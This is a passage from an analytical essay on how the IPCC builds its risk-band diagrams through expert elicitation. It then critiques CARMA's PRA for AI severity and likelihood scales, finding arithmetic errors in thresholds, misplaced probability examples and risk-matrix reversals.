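The four bands have had written definitions since 2014. Risk is *undetectable* (white) when scientists cannot detect any impact that they can attribute to climate change. It is *moderate* (yellow) when they can detect and attribute impacts with at least medium confidence, and *high* (red) when impacts are severe and widespread. *Very high* (purple) also requires that the harm is irreversible or persistent and that people or ecosystems have little ability to adapt.

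The threshold for moderate risk therefore depends partly on the available evidence, so better instruments could lower it even if the harm did not change. The two higher thresholds depend mainly on the harm.

The best estimates below, in degrees above the average for 1850–1900, come from the IPCC's 2022 report. *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions Supplementary Material* (O'Neill, van Aalst and colleagues, 2022) explains the report's method.

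| Reason for concern | To moderate | To high | To very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs | 0.5 °C | 0.9 °C | 1.5 °C |
| Extreme weather | 0.5 °C | 1.2 °C | 2.0 °C |
| Uneven distribution of impacts | 0.8 °C | 1.8 °C | 3.0 °C |
| Total impacts worldwide | 1.3 °C | 2.0 °C | 2.7–3.7 °C |
| Large-scale singular events, such as ice-sheet collapse | 0.9 °C | 2.0 °C | no best estimate |

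### How experts place a transition

In 2001 the authors agreed on the colours in discussions at their meetings and kept no systematic record of how. Critics complained that nobody could check or repeat the result. For its 2019 report on land, the IPCC used *expert elicitation*, a structured procedure for getting estimates from experts where data are lacking.

Eight of the land report's authors took part, from different chapters, regions and disciplines. They began with a shared database of findings from more than 300 articles and agreed what each band meant for their subject. For example, a risk counted as moderate if it was likely to harm fewer than a million people, or between 50 and 300 million hectares of land. Each expert then privately gave a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the temperature for every transition, with reasons. The organisers removed the names, plotted the answers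 and sent them back. Experts whose answers differed from the others' usually reread the literature before the second private round. In the third round, a facilitator led a discussion of each transition until the group agreed.

The private rounds make it harder for a dominant colleague to anchor everyone else's answers, but they don't guarantee agreement. For food supply stability, the spread of answers narrowed between the first two rounds for two of the transitions but hardly changed for the transition from moderate to high.

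O'Neill and colleagues adapted this procedure for the five reasons for concern in the 2022 report, with a separate team for each. The members came from different chapters, and some from a different volume of the IPCC's assessment, so much of the preparation went into making them use the bands alike:

1. The organisers briefed everyone with videos, a glossary, the definitions of the bands and a list of criteria for severity, such as the size of the harm, its timing and people's ability to respond.
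2. They handed out tables of relevant studies, having converted the temperatures to a common measure.
3. Each team agreed which risks belonged in its category and how much adaptation to assume, which was little or none.
4. The experts filled in their forms alone, giving a confidence level and reasons for each temperature.
5. They discussed the anonymised results online and agreed on final values. Each was supposed to argue as a "rational impartial observer", someone who weighs the whole group's knowledge instead of defending a first answer.

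The form defines the best estimate precisely, as the temperature that the true transition is equally likely to be above or below. But for the lowest and highest values, it asks only for temperatures in which the expert has "at least medium confidence", and the IPCC attaches no percentage to that phrase. Two experts with the same beliefs about the threshold could therefore give different ranges, because one might give a range they think has an 80 percent chance of containing the transition and the other a range they think has a 95 percent chance.

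### Whether the chapters agree

In *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025) collected all the embers since 2001 in one database. Almost 90 percent of them date from the IPCC's latest cycle of reports, which ended in 2023. To compare the embers, Marbaix and colleagues gave the bands the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. This treats a high risk as twice as bad as a moderate one, which they admit is partly arbitrary.

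The typical risk in the database goes from moderate to high between 1.5 °C and about 2 °C of warming in the regional chapters, and between 1.5 °C and 2.3 °C in the global ones. These ranges are close to those the separate teams chose for total impacts and for their distribution. The match is reassuring, though the teams had read much of the same literature.

As warming increases, the regional chapters begin to rate risks higher than the global chapters do, and by 3 °C the difference is about half a band. This difference could arise even if both groups use the bands in the same way, because a danger that is severe in four regions counts four times in the regional group and once in the global group. The choice of risks also affects the ratings. Most chapters assessed only dangers already identified as severe, while the ocean report included deep-sea vents and abyssal plains, which warming may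 barely affect.

Many of the regional risks that reach the top band by 3 °C are in Australia and New Zealand. Marbaix and colleagues suggest that the region may have more vulnerable ecosystems, but they can't rule out that the team that wrote its chapter approached the task differently. The database can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because no two chapters rated the same set of risks. Some regions have no ratings. The team that wrote the chapter on Central and South America drafted a diagram but dropped it, citing difficulties with the elicitation.

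### Why one threshold fell by more than three degrees

The IPCC defines large-scale singular events as relatively large, abrupt and sometimes irreversible changes, such as the break-up of an ice sheet. The 2001 diagram showed high risk from these events starting at about 5.5 °C. The 2014 report put high risk above roughly 3.6 °C, and a 2018 special report put the transition to high risk below 2 °C. In 2022 the experts put it between 1.5 and 2.5 °C, with a best estimate of 2.0 °C, so the threshold seems to have stopped falling.

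The 2022 experts placed the transition to moderate risk between 0.7 and 1.0 °C with high confidence. For very high risk, they gave a range of 2.5 to 4.0 °C with low confidence and declined to name a best estimate.

New evidence explains much of the fall. Before the 2014 report, researchers found signs that ice sheets had shrunk substantially during the last warm period between ice ages, when the world was no more than 2 °C warmer than before industrialisation. Later observations suggested that the West Antarctic ice sheet was already in the early stages of an unstable retreat. For the 2018 report, researchers also considered evidence that the Atlantic's main system of currents was slowing.

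Revisions to the temperature record explain very little of the change in thresholds between the 2014 and 2022 assessments. According to Marbaix and colleagues, better data raised the estimate of past warming by 0.08 °C, while several of the thresholds moved by roughly 1 °C.

Changes in the definitions probably raised the thresholds rather than lowered them. In 2001 red meant impacts that were more widespread or greater in magnitude, which is an easier test to meet than the later "severe and widespread". Zommers and colleagues think that the 2014 rule on attributing impacts to climate change also helped to raise the thresholds for extreme weather slightly. However, the 2001 assessment mostly used broad ranges, the highest of which was "above 3 °C" of further warming. Its 5.5 °C figure is therefore less precise than it looks, and some of the apparent fall may come from reading a rough drawing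 too exactly.

The effect of new judges is harder to rule out. Only two of the nineteen people who wrote the relevant chapter in 2007 had worked on its 2001 predecessor. Between the two reports, the midpoint of the transition to high risk, averaged across the reasons for concern, fell from 2.85 °C to 1.5 °C. The 2007 report left out the updated diagram, which Smith, Schneider and colleagues (2009) published separately in *Assessing dangerous climate change*. According to Zommers and colleagues, Smith and colleagues explained the change by saying that scientists had learned more about extreme weather and about which regions were most exposed, especially in Africa.

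A direct test would be to give a new panel only the studies available in 2001 and see whether it also arrived at 5.5 °C. Without such a test, the best evidence comes from the other bars. The thresholds for threatened ecosystems and for the distribution of impacts stayed fairly stable over several reports, although the panels changed too. If each new panel had simply been more alarmed than the last, those thresholds should have dropped as well. In 2017, several of the 2014 authors also reviewed their judgements against newer literature and confirmed most of them, but this was not a severe test because they were checking their own work.

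Zommers and colleagues conclude that advances in science explain most of the changes, but concede that a full answer would need more analysis. Their conclusion seems right for singular events. Many of them had taken part in the process they were assessing, but they published enough detail for an outsider to dispute their assessment.

### Words with fixed probabilities

The IPCC also assigns fixed probability ranges to certain words. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent, while "unlikely" means at most 33 percent and "very unlikely" at most 10 percent. A separate scale of *confidence*, from very low to very high, describes how much evidence there is and how well it agrees. The embers use this confidence scale, which has no numbers.

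For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), the psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested whether readers understand the probability words. They showed people sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and asked what probability each one expressed. The answers differed from the IPCC's definitions even when readers had those definitions in front of them, and they varied with what readers already believed about climate change.

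*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) extended the test to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, who read the sentences in 17 languages. Readers interpreted the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean something less probable and "very unlikely" something more probable. Printing the range beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", brought their answers closer to the official meanings, helped them tell the terms apart, and made readers of different translations agree more closely. An earlier US experiment by the same group had found that the numbers helped readers whatever their political views.

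Any scale that uses words could easily adopt this remedy. It works less well for very rare events, because the IPCC's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1 percent. The term could describe both the 1 percent chance of human extinction by 2100 estimated by the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters and the 1 in 15 million chance estimated by members of the public.

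### Climate change as a reference event

Climate change also serves as a reference event for AI, including in a severity table that the next section describes. *Exceeding 1.5 °C Global Warming Could Trigger Multiple Climate Tipping Points* (2022), by Armstrong McKay and colleagues, reviews the evidence on 16 parts of the climate system that could pass a point beyond which change sustains itself. Four of them show that "a climate tipping point" specifies little as a reference event, even though the phrase suggests a definite moment when something breaks.

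| What tips | Best estimate of threshold | Range | Approximate time to unfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical coral reefs | 1.5 °C | 1.0–2.0 °C | 10 years |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1.0–3.0 °C | 2,000 years |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 2.0–6.0 °C | 100 years |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 4.0 °C | 1.4–8.0 °C | 50 years |

The range for the Atlantic circulation is so wide that the threshold could be just above today's temperature or beyond any warming that most scientists expect this century. Even an exact threshold would not determine how severe the loss would be. The reefs and the ice sheet have the same best estimate, yet losing the reefs would take about a decade and damage fisheries and tourism, while losing the ice sheet would raise the sea by several metres over many centuries. A rater thinking of the reefs will set a much lower threshold for "catastrophic" than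 one thinking of submerged coastal cities.

The speed of the harm also complicates the comparison, because slow harm gives people a chance to avoid it. The 2014 IPCC report judged that societies could adapt to the rise in sea level if the ice took about a thousand years to melt. The same rise within a century would be far worse.

Deaths are also hard to assign to climate change. Heat deaths are among the easier ones to attribute, because researchers can compare deaths on hot days with the number they would expect in a cooler world. *The burden of heat-related mortality attributable to recent human-induced climate change* (Vicedo-Cabrera et al., 2021) did this for 732 places in 43 countries and attributed 37 percent of deaths from summer heat to human-caused warming. No comparably simple calculation exists for a death in a famine that follows a drought, a civil war and a government's refusal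 to import grain.

Researchers have done little work on the most extreme climate outcomes. *Climate Endgame* (2022), a paper calling for more study of catastrophic warming, found that the closest attempts to examine how climate change might cause human extinction were popular books. It does offer some more definite events, such as maize production falling by more than 10 percent in the four largest growing regions. The yearly chance of that rises from 7 percent at 2 °C of warming to 86 percent at 4 °C. "A loss of a tenth of the main maize harvest" would make a better reference event than "a tipping point", though a rater would still need to know how many people go hungry as a result.

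The IPCC's top risk band, "very high", cannot simply serve as a catastrophe threshold for AI. It means severe and lasting harm to whatever is being assessed, and threatened ecosystems reach it at 1.5 °C of warming. People who say that AI might be as bad as a nuclear war do not mean harm like the loss of coral reefs. *The existential risk space of climate change* (2022) notes that the IPCC's 2014 report did not use the word "existential" at all, and that the special reports of the following cycle hardly used it.

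### An IPCC for AI

Several people have proposed an IPCC for AI. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, argued for one in the Financial Times in October 2023. They wanted an independent body of experts to tell governments what AI systems can do and what is probably coming next, because they thought lawmakers could not regulate well without understanding the technology. The body would gather existing research, as the IPCC does, and leave policy to governments.

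Two efforts now aim to give governments a shared account of the evidence on AI, as the IPCC does for climate. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first full edition appeared in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel to summarize the evidence each year. Defenders of these efforts have a good case, because much of what governments hear about AI comes from companies that sell it, and a shared account lets countries debate what to do without first arguing about the facts. The IPCC took some care to separate the evidence from the decisions. In 2007 it listed seven criteria for judging a risk but applied only six, leaving policymakers to judge the importance of the system at risk.

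An AI panel could repeat its expert elicitation every year. The elicitation in the 2022 report took only about four to six weeks, and most of the time goes into reviewing the literature and getting drafts through several rounds of comment. Yearly elicitation would address the common objection that AI moves too fast for this method. Updates eight years apart, like the 2014 and 2022 versions of the embers, would be useless for AI.

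The procedure is the most useful part for AI researchers to borrow. Experts could agree on definitions before giving numbers, answer privately first, give their reasons, and rate the same categories again in later years. Readers could then examine why a threshold moved, as they can for ice sheets but not for the Doomsday Clock. The lower bands would be easier to fill in than the upper ones, since moderate risk requires only harm that researchers can detect and trace to its cause. In Marbaix and colleagues' database, experts had very high confidence in 19 percent of the global transitions to moderate risk and in almost none of the transitions to higher bands. Experts would probably also be less confident about the upper bands of an AI diagram, where people most want an answer.

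AI has no equivalent of the temperature scale. The IPCC has sometimes used other axes, including sea level, carbon dioxide concentration and, for one set of embers, the area of land planted with crops for fuel. Someone could plot AI risks against the computing power used to train a model. But better training methods let developers get more ability from the same computing power, so a bar drawn this year might be wrong next year even if nobody had changed their mind about the danger. Warming has a milder version of this problem, because 2 °C does more harm if it arrives quickly. Scientists also disagree about details of how to measure warming. The IPCC multiplied sea surface warming by 1.44 to put ocean risks on the common scale, while 20th-century observations suggest a factor of about 1.25. But they agree that a world at 3 °C is hotter than one at 2 °C, and physics connects that difference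 to melting ice.

The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans shows one way to rely less on a single measure. It scored coastal places on nine factors, such as flooding, erosion and the density of buildings, and subtracted points for protective measures like sea walls. The totals, from 0 to 75, determined the colours. An AI panel could score how capable a system is, how many people can use it and how good its safeguards are. Zommers and colleagues caution that even for coasts, researchers still need to check how well the scores match the real risk. Researchers can use past floods to do that, but an AI panel would have no past catastrophes to use.

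## An AI severity scale with nuclear war in its top band

The Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), an American non-profit project, has published a severity scale for AI with reference events at every level, from a car crash to nuclear war between major powers. The scale is part of PRA for AI, a framework that adapts probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which reactor engineers use, to AI systems.

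According to PRA for AI's main web page, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the results should help people decide whether to develop or release a system. The tool is a spreadsheet workbook that PRA for AI released in October 2024 and updated that November to version 0.9.1-alpha. The "alpha" label means it is unfinished, which excuses some of the mistakes below. CARMA deserves credit for publishing enough numbers for outsiders to find the mistakes.

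### From a scenario to a risk level

An assessor starts from a list of an AI system's features and surroundings, which CARMA sorts into ten groups, including reasoning, high-risk knowledge and effects on the biosphere. For each group, the assessor asks what harm would become possible if that kind of feature were as strong as it could plausibly be and everything else stayed the same. The harm may come from a system doing something dangerous very well or failing at something useful. The assessor records each danger as a chain of steps that ends in damage to people or nature.

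Each scenario gets a severity level from 1 to 6 and a likelihood level from 0 to 8. The likelihood covers a period fixed in advance, such as one or five years. A *risk matrix*, a table that combines the two levels, then gives a risk score from 0 to 9.

Suppose a team is considering whether criminals could use an AI system to cut off a city's power within five years. It puts the chance that a capable group tries at 10 percent. Testers got past the system's safeguards in 30 percent of their attempts, so the team uses 30 percent as the chance that the group does too. It estimates that an attack that gets this far has a 1 percent chance of killing at least 700 people. Multiplying the three gives 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. That falls in the likelihood band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and with severity level 3 the matrix gives a risk level of 4. If the team had put the last chance at 5 percent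 instead, the risk level would be 5. A fivefold error at one step therefore changes the risk level by at most one here.

This tolerance is one of CARMA's reasons for using bands. Like Turchin and Denkenberger, CARMA also wants to avoid false precision, and bands spare assessors from putting an error range on every figure. CARMA includes reference events so that different assessors use the bands in the same way. It expects an assessor to judge how far the scenario differs from an example.

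Anchoring is supposed to work in much the same way. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people who saw the wheel of fortune started from its number and adjusted too little, and CARMA's assessors could do the same. CARMA acknowledges this danger, and worries mainly that assessors will overlook harms that don't resemble any of the examples.

### The six levels

The severity table has a row for each of several kinds of harm. The following selection leaves out money and jobs, which come later.

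| Level | Deaths, at least | Conflict | Environment | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 | Small trade sanctions | Local chemical spill | Bad multi-car crash |
| 2, tragic | 20 | Border skirmishes | Major oil spill | Plane crash |
| 3, severe | 700 | Limited regional war | Major industrial accident | September 11 attacks, Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | Major power conflict in a strategic region | Rapid ice sheet collapse | Iraq War, Brexit |
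| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | Large-scale invasion or conventional war | Runaway climate change tipping point reached | Second World War |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | Nuclear war between major nuclear powers | Global ecosystem collapse | Third World War |

CARMA also gives hypothetical AI scenarios for each level. At level 1, an AI system devises a new scam that steals about $20 million. At level 6, an AI system creates and uses new weapons of mass destruction. In another level 6 scenario, governments rely on strategic advice from an AI system that overlooks crucial possibilities and leads them into a preventable catastrophe. This scenario is hard to use as a reference event because it describes how the catastrophe happens but not how large it is.

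The death figures are the clearest part of the table, but they don't always match the level of the events listed beside them. An all-out nuclear war, for example, belongs in level 5 if the assessor counts only the 360 million people killed directly, and in level 6 if the assessor accepts the famine estimates. An assessor who thinks an AI disaster could kill 400 million people would choose level 5 from the death column, but could choose level 6 by judging the disaster to be about as bad as a nuclear war.

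The tipping point in level 5 raises a problem of timing as well as uncertainty about where such points lie. A tipping point is "reached" at one moment, but most of the deaths could come decades or centuries later. If an AI system pushed the climate past such a point in year three of a five-year assessment period, the assessor would have to decide whether to count a level 5 harm immediately, as the example suggests, or only when people die, as the death column suggests.

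### Where the death limits come from

CARMA calculated the limits from the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and so on). The upper limit of level *n* is the product of the 8th to the (*n* + 7)th Fibonacci numbers, rounded:

*U*(*n*) = *F*(8) × *F*(9) × … × *F*(*n* + 7).

Level 1 therefore ends at 21 deaths, level 2 at 21 × 34, level 3 at 21 × 34 × 55, and so on. The rounded upper limit of each level is the threshold for the next.

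| Level | New factor | Product | Next level begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| 2 | 34 | 714 | 700 |
| 3 | 55 | 39,270 | 40,000 |
| 4 | 89 | 3,495,030 | 3.5 million |
| 5 | 144 | 503,284,320 | 500 million |
| 6 | 233 | 117,265,246,560 | no further level |

The new factor is also the ratio between the band's upper and lower limits. The worst level 1 disaster kills about 21 times as many people as the mildest, and at level 5 the ratio is about 144. Each band is wider than the one before except the top band, because the formula sets its upper limit at 117 billion deaths and only about 8 billion people are alive.

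CARMA uses steps of growing size because, it says, the damage done by AI can cascade through society to very different scales. That is a reason for widening bands, but not for Fibonacci numbers in particular, since any sequence of growing factors would widen them. CARMA chose its starting point in the Fibonacci sequence so that the levels would fall at practical sizes.

If the scale had five equal steps from 1 to 500 million deaths, each would be a factor of 55, with thresholds at about 55, 3,000, 166,000 and 9 million. The September 11 attacks, which killed 2,977 people, would drop to level 2, alongside an ordinary plane crash. CARMA's spacing gives more detail among smaller disasters and less among larger ones. This makes some sense, because people have records of small disasters and can tell them apart, while hardly anyone can intuitively grasp the difference between 5 million deaths and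 100 million. But it makes the scale coarsest in the range that worries people most about AI.

Unlike Grey and Segerie's scale, CARMA's has no separate level for human extinction. A disaster that killed 500 million people, about 6 percent of humanity, gets the same severity score as one that killed everyone. Assessors can explain the difference in their notes, but the score doesn't reflect it.

### Dollars, jobs and deaths

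CARMA set the death thresholds first, then looked for equally severe amounts of other harms. Each level therefore has an *implied exchange rate*, the amount of one harm that counts as much as one unit of another. Dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold gives the rate in dollars per death. If the thresholds at each level are equally severe, this rate should stay roughly the same from level to level or change for a stated reason.

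| Level | Deaths | Damage | Dollars per death | People out of work for a year or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million | 300 |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million | 6,000 |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million | 200,000 |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million | 12 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million | 15,000 |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million | Most people cannot earn enough to live |

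Ten million dollars per death is a sensible rate, since US agencies use figures about that size or somewhat higher when they judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Four of the six levels follow this rate exactly.

The damage threshold for level 4 seems to be missing a zero. At $10 million per death, the level should begin at $400 billion instead of $40 billion. The job column supports this guess. Levels 1 to 3 imply about $33,000 to $35,000 of damage per job lost, but level 4 implies only about $3,300. A threshold of $400 billion would raise that to $33,000. One of CARMA's invented scenarios for level 4 also involves $500 billion of damage, just above the corrected threshold.

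The table puts an AI-assisted cyberattack that does $100 billion of damage and kills nobody in level 4. At $10 million per death, though, that damage is equivalent to 10,000 deaths, which belongs in level 3. If the chance of such an attack were between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the difference would raise its risk level from 6 to 7.

The job column has a more obvious fault. Its thresholds rise from 300 to 12 million over the first four levels, then drop to 15,000 at level 5. Read literally, a company that put 15,000 people out of work for a year would have caused an extreme disaster, comparable to the Second World War. By the column's other figures, that loss is well within level 2. Up to level 4, about 300 lost jobs count as one death, so level 5 should begin at around a billion jobs. Few assessors would accept the printed figure, but those who noticed the mistake would have to guess CARMA's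 intended threshold.

Level 6 is harder to judge. At $10 million per death, it would begin at $5,000 trillion, which is roughly forty years of world economic output and more than there is to destroy. The printed threshold of $400 trillion is more than three years of output, which seems reasonable for the collapse of the world economy. CARMA may well have lowered the rate on purpose, but assessors should know about it, because $400 trillion equals only 40 million deaths at the rate used in level 5. A purely economic disaster can therefore reach the top band much more easily than a deadly one.

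### Whether the reference events fit their levels

The death tolls of the historical disasters in the table all fit their levels. The deadliest plane crash, the 1977 collision of two airliners on Tenerife, killed 583 people, still within level 2. Hurricane Katrina killed between about 1,400 and 1,800, depending on the count. Estimates of deaths in the Iraq War range from roughly 150,000 to more than 600,000, all within level 4. The Second World War killed some 60 to 80 million people. CARMA's other example for level 5, a pandemic worse than Covid-19, also fits, since the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths from Covid in 2020 and 2021 alone.

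Some of them fit less well by other measures. Katrina did about $125 billion of damage, which puts it in level 4 by the dollar column. Restoring the missing zero would move it back to level 3, where its death toll already places it. A "significant global market correction" is also in level 3, whose dollar range is $7 billion to $40 billion. But the world's shares are worth more than $100 trillion, so a fall of 10 percent, the usual meaning of a correction, would wipe out over $10 trillion. An assessor could reply that a fall in share prices isn't damage in the way a flooded city is, and the table doesn't settle the question.

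The Iraq War appears in level 4, but it began with a large-scale invasion, which is a reference event for level 5. Anyone using these two examples to rate an imagined AI-caused war like it would find support for both levels.

None of the level 6 events has happened. They include a third world war and, in CARMA's other example, a pandemic of Ebola with a long incubation period. The worst Ebola epidemic so far, in West Africa from 2013 to 2016, killed about 11,000 people, and it would have had to kill more than 40,000 times as many to qualify. No historical event could replace these examples, at least by number of deaths. When the Black Death reached Europe in 1347, fewer than 500 million people were alive, so a plague that killed everyone would have counted as level 5. Assessors can compare an AI risk with real events up to the Second World War, but they have to guess once the label changes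 to "globally catastrophic".

### Coins, cards and lottery tickets

The likelihood scale is simpler. Apart from the lowest level, each band covers one order of magnitude, from level 8 (1 in 10 or more) down to level 1 (between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million). The reference events come from games, sport and nature, and serve the same purpose as the example odds in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey.

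Seven of the examples involve only dice, coins or a five-card poker hand, so anyone can calculate their odds exactly. Four of the seven are in the wrong band. The three in the right band include 20 heads in a row, which has odds of about 1 in a million.

| Example | Actual chance | Band in the table | Correct band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven heads in a row | 1 in 128 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
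| Two sixes, three times in a row | 1 in 46,656 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Straight flush | about 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Four of a kind | 1 in 4,165 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |

Seven heads in a row falls just outside its band, though six in a row, at 1 in 64, would have fit. The two poker hands are swapped, and the dice are two bands off.

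The sports examples are harder to check, but at least one looks wrong as well. A major league baseball player hits a home run in about 1 in 30 official at-bats, but the table puts this in the band above 1 in 10. An amateur golfer's chance of a hole-in-one on a single short hole is perhaps 1 in 12,500, a figure golf writers often quote. A whole round has about four such holes, so the chance per round is near 1 in 3,000, but CARMA puts it in a band of 1 in 100,000 or lower.

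The errors in the examples shouldn't affect an assessor who uses only the numbers. But CARMA included the examples for people who find the numbers hard to picture, and the errors will distort those people's estimates. Someone who judges an AI disaster to be about as likely as four of a kind will pick a band that is too low, which will usually lower the risk level by one.

A gap lower on the scale could have a bigger effect. Level 1 ends at 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸), and level 0, for things that are practically impossible, begins at 1 in a trillion (10⁻¹²). No band covers the four orders of magnitude between them. CARMA's own example of a major lottery jackpot can fall into this gap, since the chance of winning the American Powerball with one ticket is about 1 in 292 million. Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, which CARMA cites as a model of what PRA can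 achieve, also falls into it.

An assessor who puts the chance of a level 6 disaster at 1 in a billion has to round up to likelihood level 1, which gives a risk level of 6, or down to level 0, which gives a risk level of 0. Extending level 1 or adding more bands would solve this, though someone would still have to decide where the score drops to zero.

### Expected deaths in the risk matrix

One way to check the matrix is to multiply the number of deaths by their probability. This gives the *expected deaths*, the average toll if the same situation occurred many times. The table below covers the four higher severity levels and most of the likelihood levels. Each cell gives the risk level, followed in brackets by the expected deaths when both severity and likelihood are at the lower limits of their bands.

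| Chance, at least | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 | Severity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 (70) | 8 (4,000) | 9 (350,000) | 9 (50 million) |
| 1 in 100 | 6 (7) | 7 (400) | 8 (35,000) | 9 (5 million) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 (0.7) | 6 (40) | 7 (3,500) | 8 (500,000) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 (0.07) | 5 (4) | 6 (350) | 8 (50,000) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 (0.007) | 4 (0.4) | 6 (35) | 7 (5,000) |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 (0.0007) | 4 (0.04) | 5 (3.5) | 7 (500) |

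A 1 in 10,000 chance of 3.5 million deaths means 350 expected deaths and gets a risk level of 6. A 1 in 10 chance of 700 deaths means 70 expected deaths, a fifth as many, yet it gets a 7. A developer that followed the scores and had time to fix only one of the two problems would fix the one with fewer expected deaths.

At the lower limits, this is the worst reversal between any two cells, excluding the bottom row for practically impossible events. The score otherwise follows expected deaths quite well, with each level worth very roughly a factor of ten. But scenarios are rarely at the lower limits. One with severity 5 might kill almost 500 million people and have a chance of almost 1 in 1,000. It would still score 6 and rank below the scenario with 70 expected deaths, despite having nearly 500,000.

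The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that reversals of this kind are hard to avoid. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), he proved that matrices can give a higher rating to a smaller risk, and can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. They do worst when severe harms are rare and mild ones common. His simplest example is a matrix with two rows and two columns, in which probability and severity both run from 0 to 1 and are divided at 0.5. A risk below 0.5 on both rates "low", and a risk above 0.5 on only one rates "medium". A risk with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has a product of 0.065 and rates "medium", while one with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 has a product of 0.14, more than twice as much, and rates "low". If probability and severity add up to 0.75 for every risk in a set, as they do for these two, choosing by the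 matrix can be worse than choosing at random.

Disasters mostly follow the pattern Cox warned about, since large ones are much rarer than small ones. It helps that CARMA's matrix has far more cells than his example. The matrix also easily passes his most basic test, that everything in the top category should be worse than everything in the bottom one. A risk level of 9 means at least 350,000 expected deaths, and a 0 means fewer than 0.01, provided that nobody uses the bottom band to fill the gap. Cox's objections apply to the levels between, where assessors make most of the difficult comparisons.

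The forecasts of extinction from AI described earlier illustrate his point that very different risks can share a rating, since they all belong in severity level 6.

| Forecasters | Chance by 2100 | Risk level | Average chance per year | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3% | 9 | 1 in 2,600 | 8 |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 8 | 1 in 20,000 | 7 |
| Public, after reading examples | 1 in 30 million | 6 | 1 in 2.3 billion | 6 or 0 |

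For the period to 2100, the experts' estimate is 900,000 times the public's, but their risk levels, 9 and 6, are only three apart. Someone who saw only those scores would hardly guess how much the two groups differed. The scores also depend on the period, since rating a single year instead of the rest of the century lowers the first two by one and puts the public's estimate in the gap.

CARMA can reasonably reply that it does not present the risk levels as expected deaths. The levels also cover money, jobs, the environment and social order, and a regulator may have good reasons to act first on a harm that is likely and well understood. CARMA considers the written scenarios and reasons at least as important as the scores, and wants people to read them together.

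The reply is correct, but it doesn't explain this ordering. People who reject expected deaths usually want to give extra weight to the largest catastrophes, because society might not recover from them. The matrix instead gives the scenario with 3.5 million possible deaths less weight than its expected toll would justify. CARMA also relies on expected values elsewhere, when it argues that even a very small chance of a global catastrophe deserves attention. If the ordering reflects some other judgement, CARMA could state it so that readers can decide whether they share it.

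### Keeping the highest estimate

CARMA recommends that teams, not individuals, carry out assessments. As in the IPCC's expert elicitations, the members first make their estimates separately and then discuss wide differences. PRA for AI describes the procedure as inspired by the Delphi method of repeated expert consultation. The members don't have to agree. If their estimates still differ, the team keeps the highest one to avoid understating the danger.

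The report card repeats this rule. It gives each of the ten groups the score of its worst scenario and also reports the highest score overall. The rule makes sense here, because if an AI system is harmless in nine groups but could start a pandemic in the tenth, an average would hide the pandemic risk.

Taking the highest score among several assessors is different, because they are all judging the same scenario. One estimate is the highest partly because its author knows something the others missed, and partly because of error. The larger the team, the larger its biggest overestimate is likely to be.

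Suppose assessors estimate the logarithm of a probability with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The higher of two estimates will typically be about 4 times too high. With five assessors, the highest will be about 15 times too high, and with ten, about 35 times. If discussion halved the standard deviation, the factor for five assessors would drop to about 4.

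Two equally dangerous AI systems could therefore get scores that differ by a factor of about nine, nearly a whole likelihood band, because ten people assessed one and two assessed the other. This would distort the comparisons CARMA wants people to be able to make between systems and between versions of the same system. The report card names the assessors, so a reader could notice that the teams differ in size, but CARMA gives no way to correct for the difference.

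A team could also overstate a risk by combining the highest severity and the highest likelihood from different members' estimates. Suppose one member expects a level 6 disaster with a chance of just over 1 in a million, and another expects a level 3 disaster with a chance of 1 in 10. Each estimate has a risk level of 7. Combining them this way would give a level 6 disaster with a chance of 1 in 10 and a risk level of 9, which neither member believes. CARMA's rule of keeping the highest risk estimate avoids this as long as the team keeps each member's severity and likelihood together.

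There is still a good case for caution, because understating the risk of a catastrophe could do far more harm than overstating it, and a single dissenter is sometimes the only person who has seen how things could go wrong. But caution is counted twice when an assessor rounds an estimate up to be safe and the team then adopts that estimate because it is the highest. The team could instead report its median beside its highest estimate and let readers decide how cautious to be.

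## Death and dollar thresholds in an expert study and in AI law

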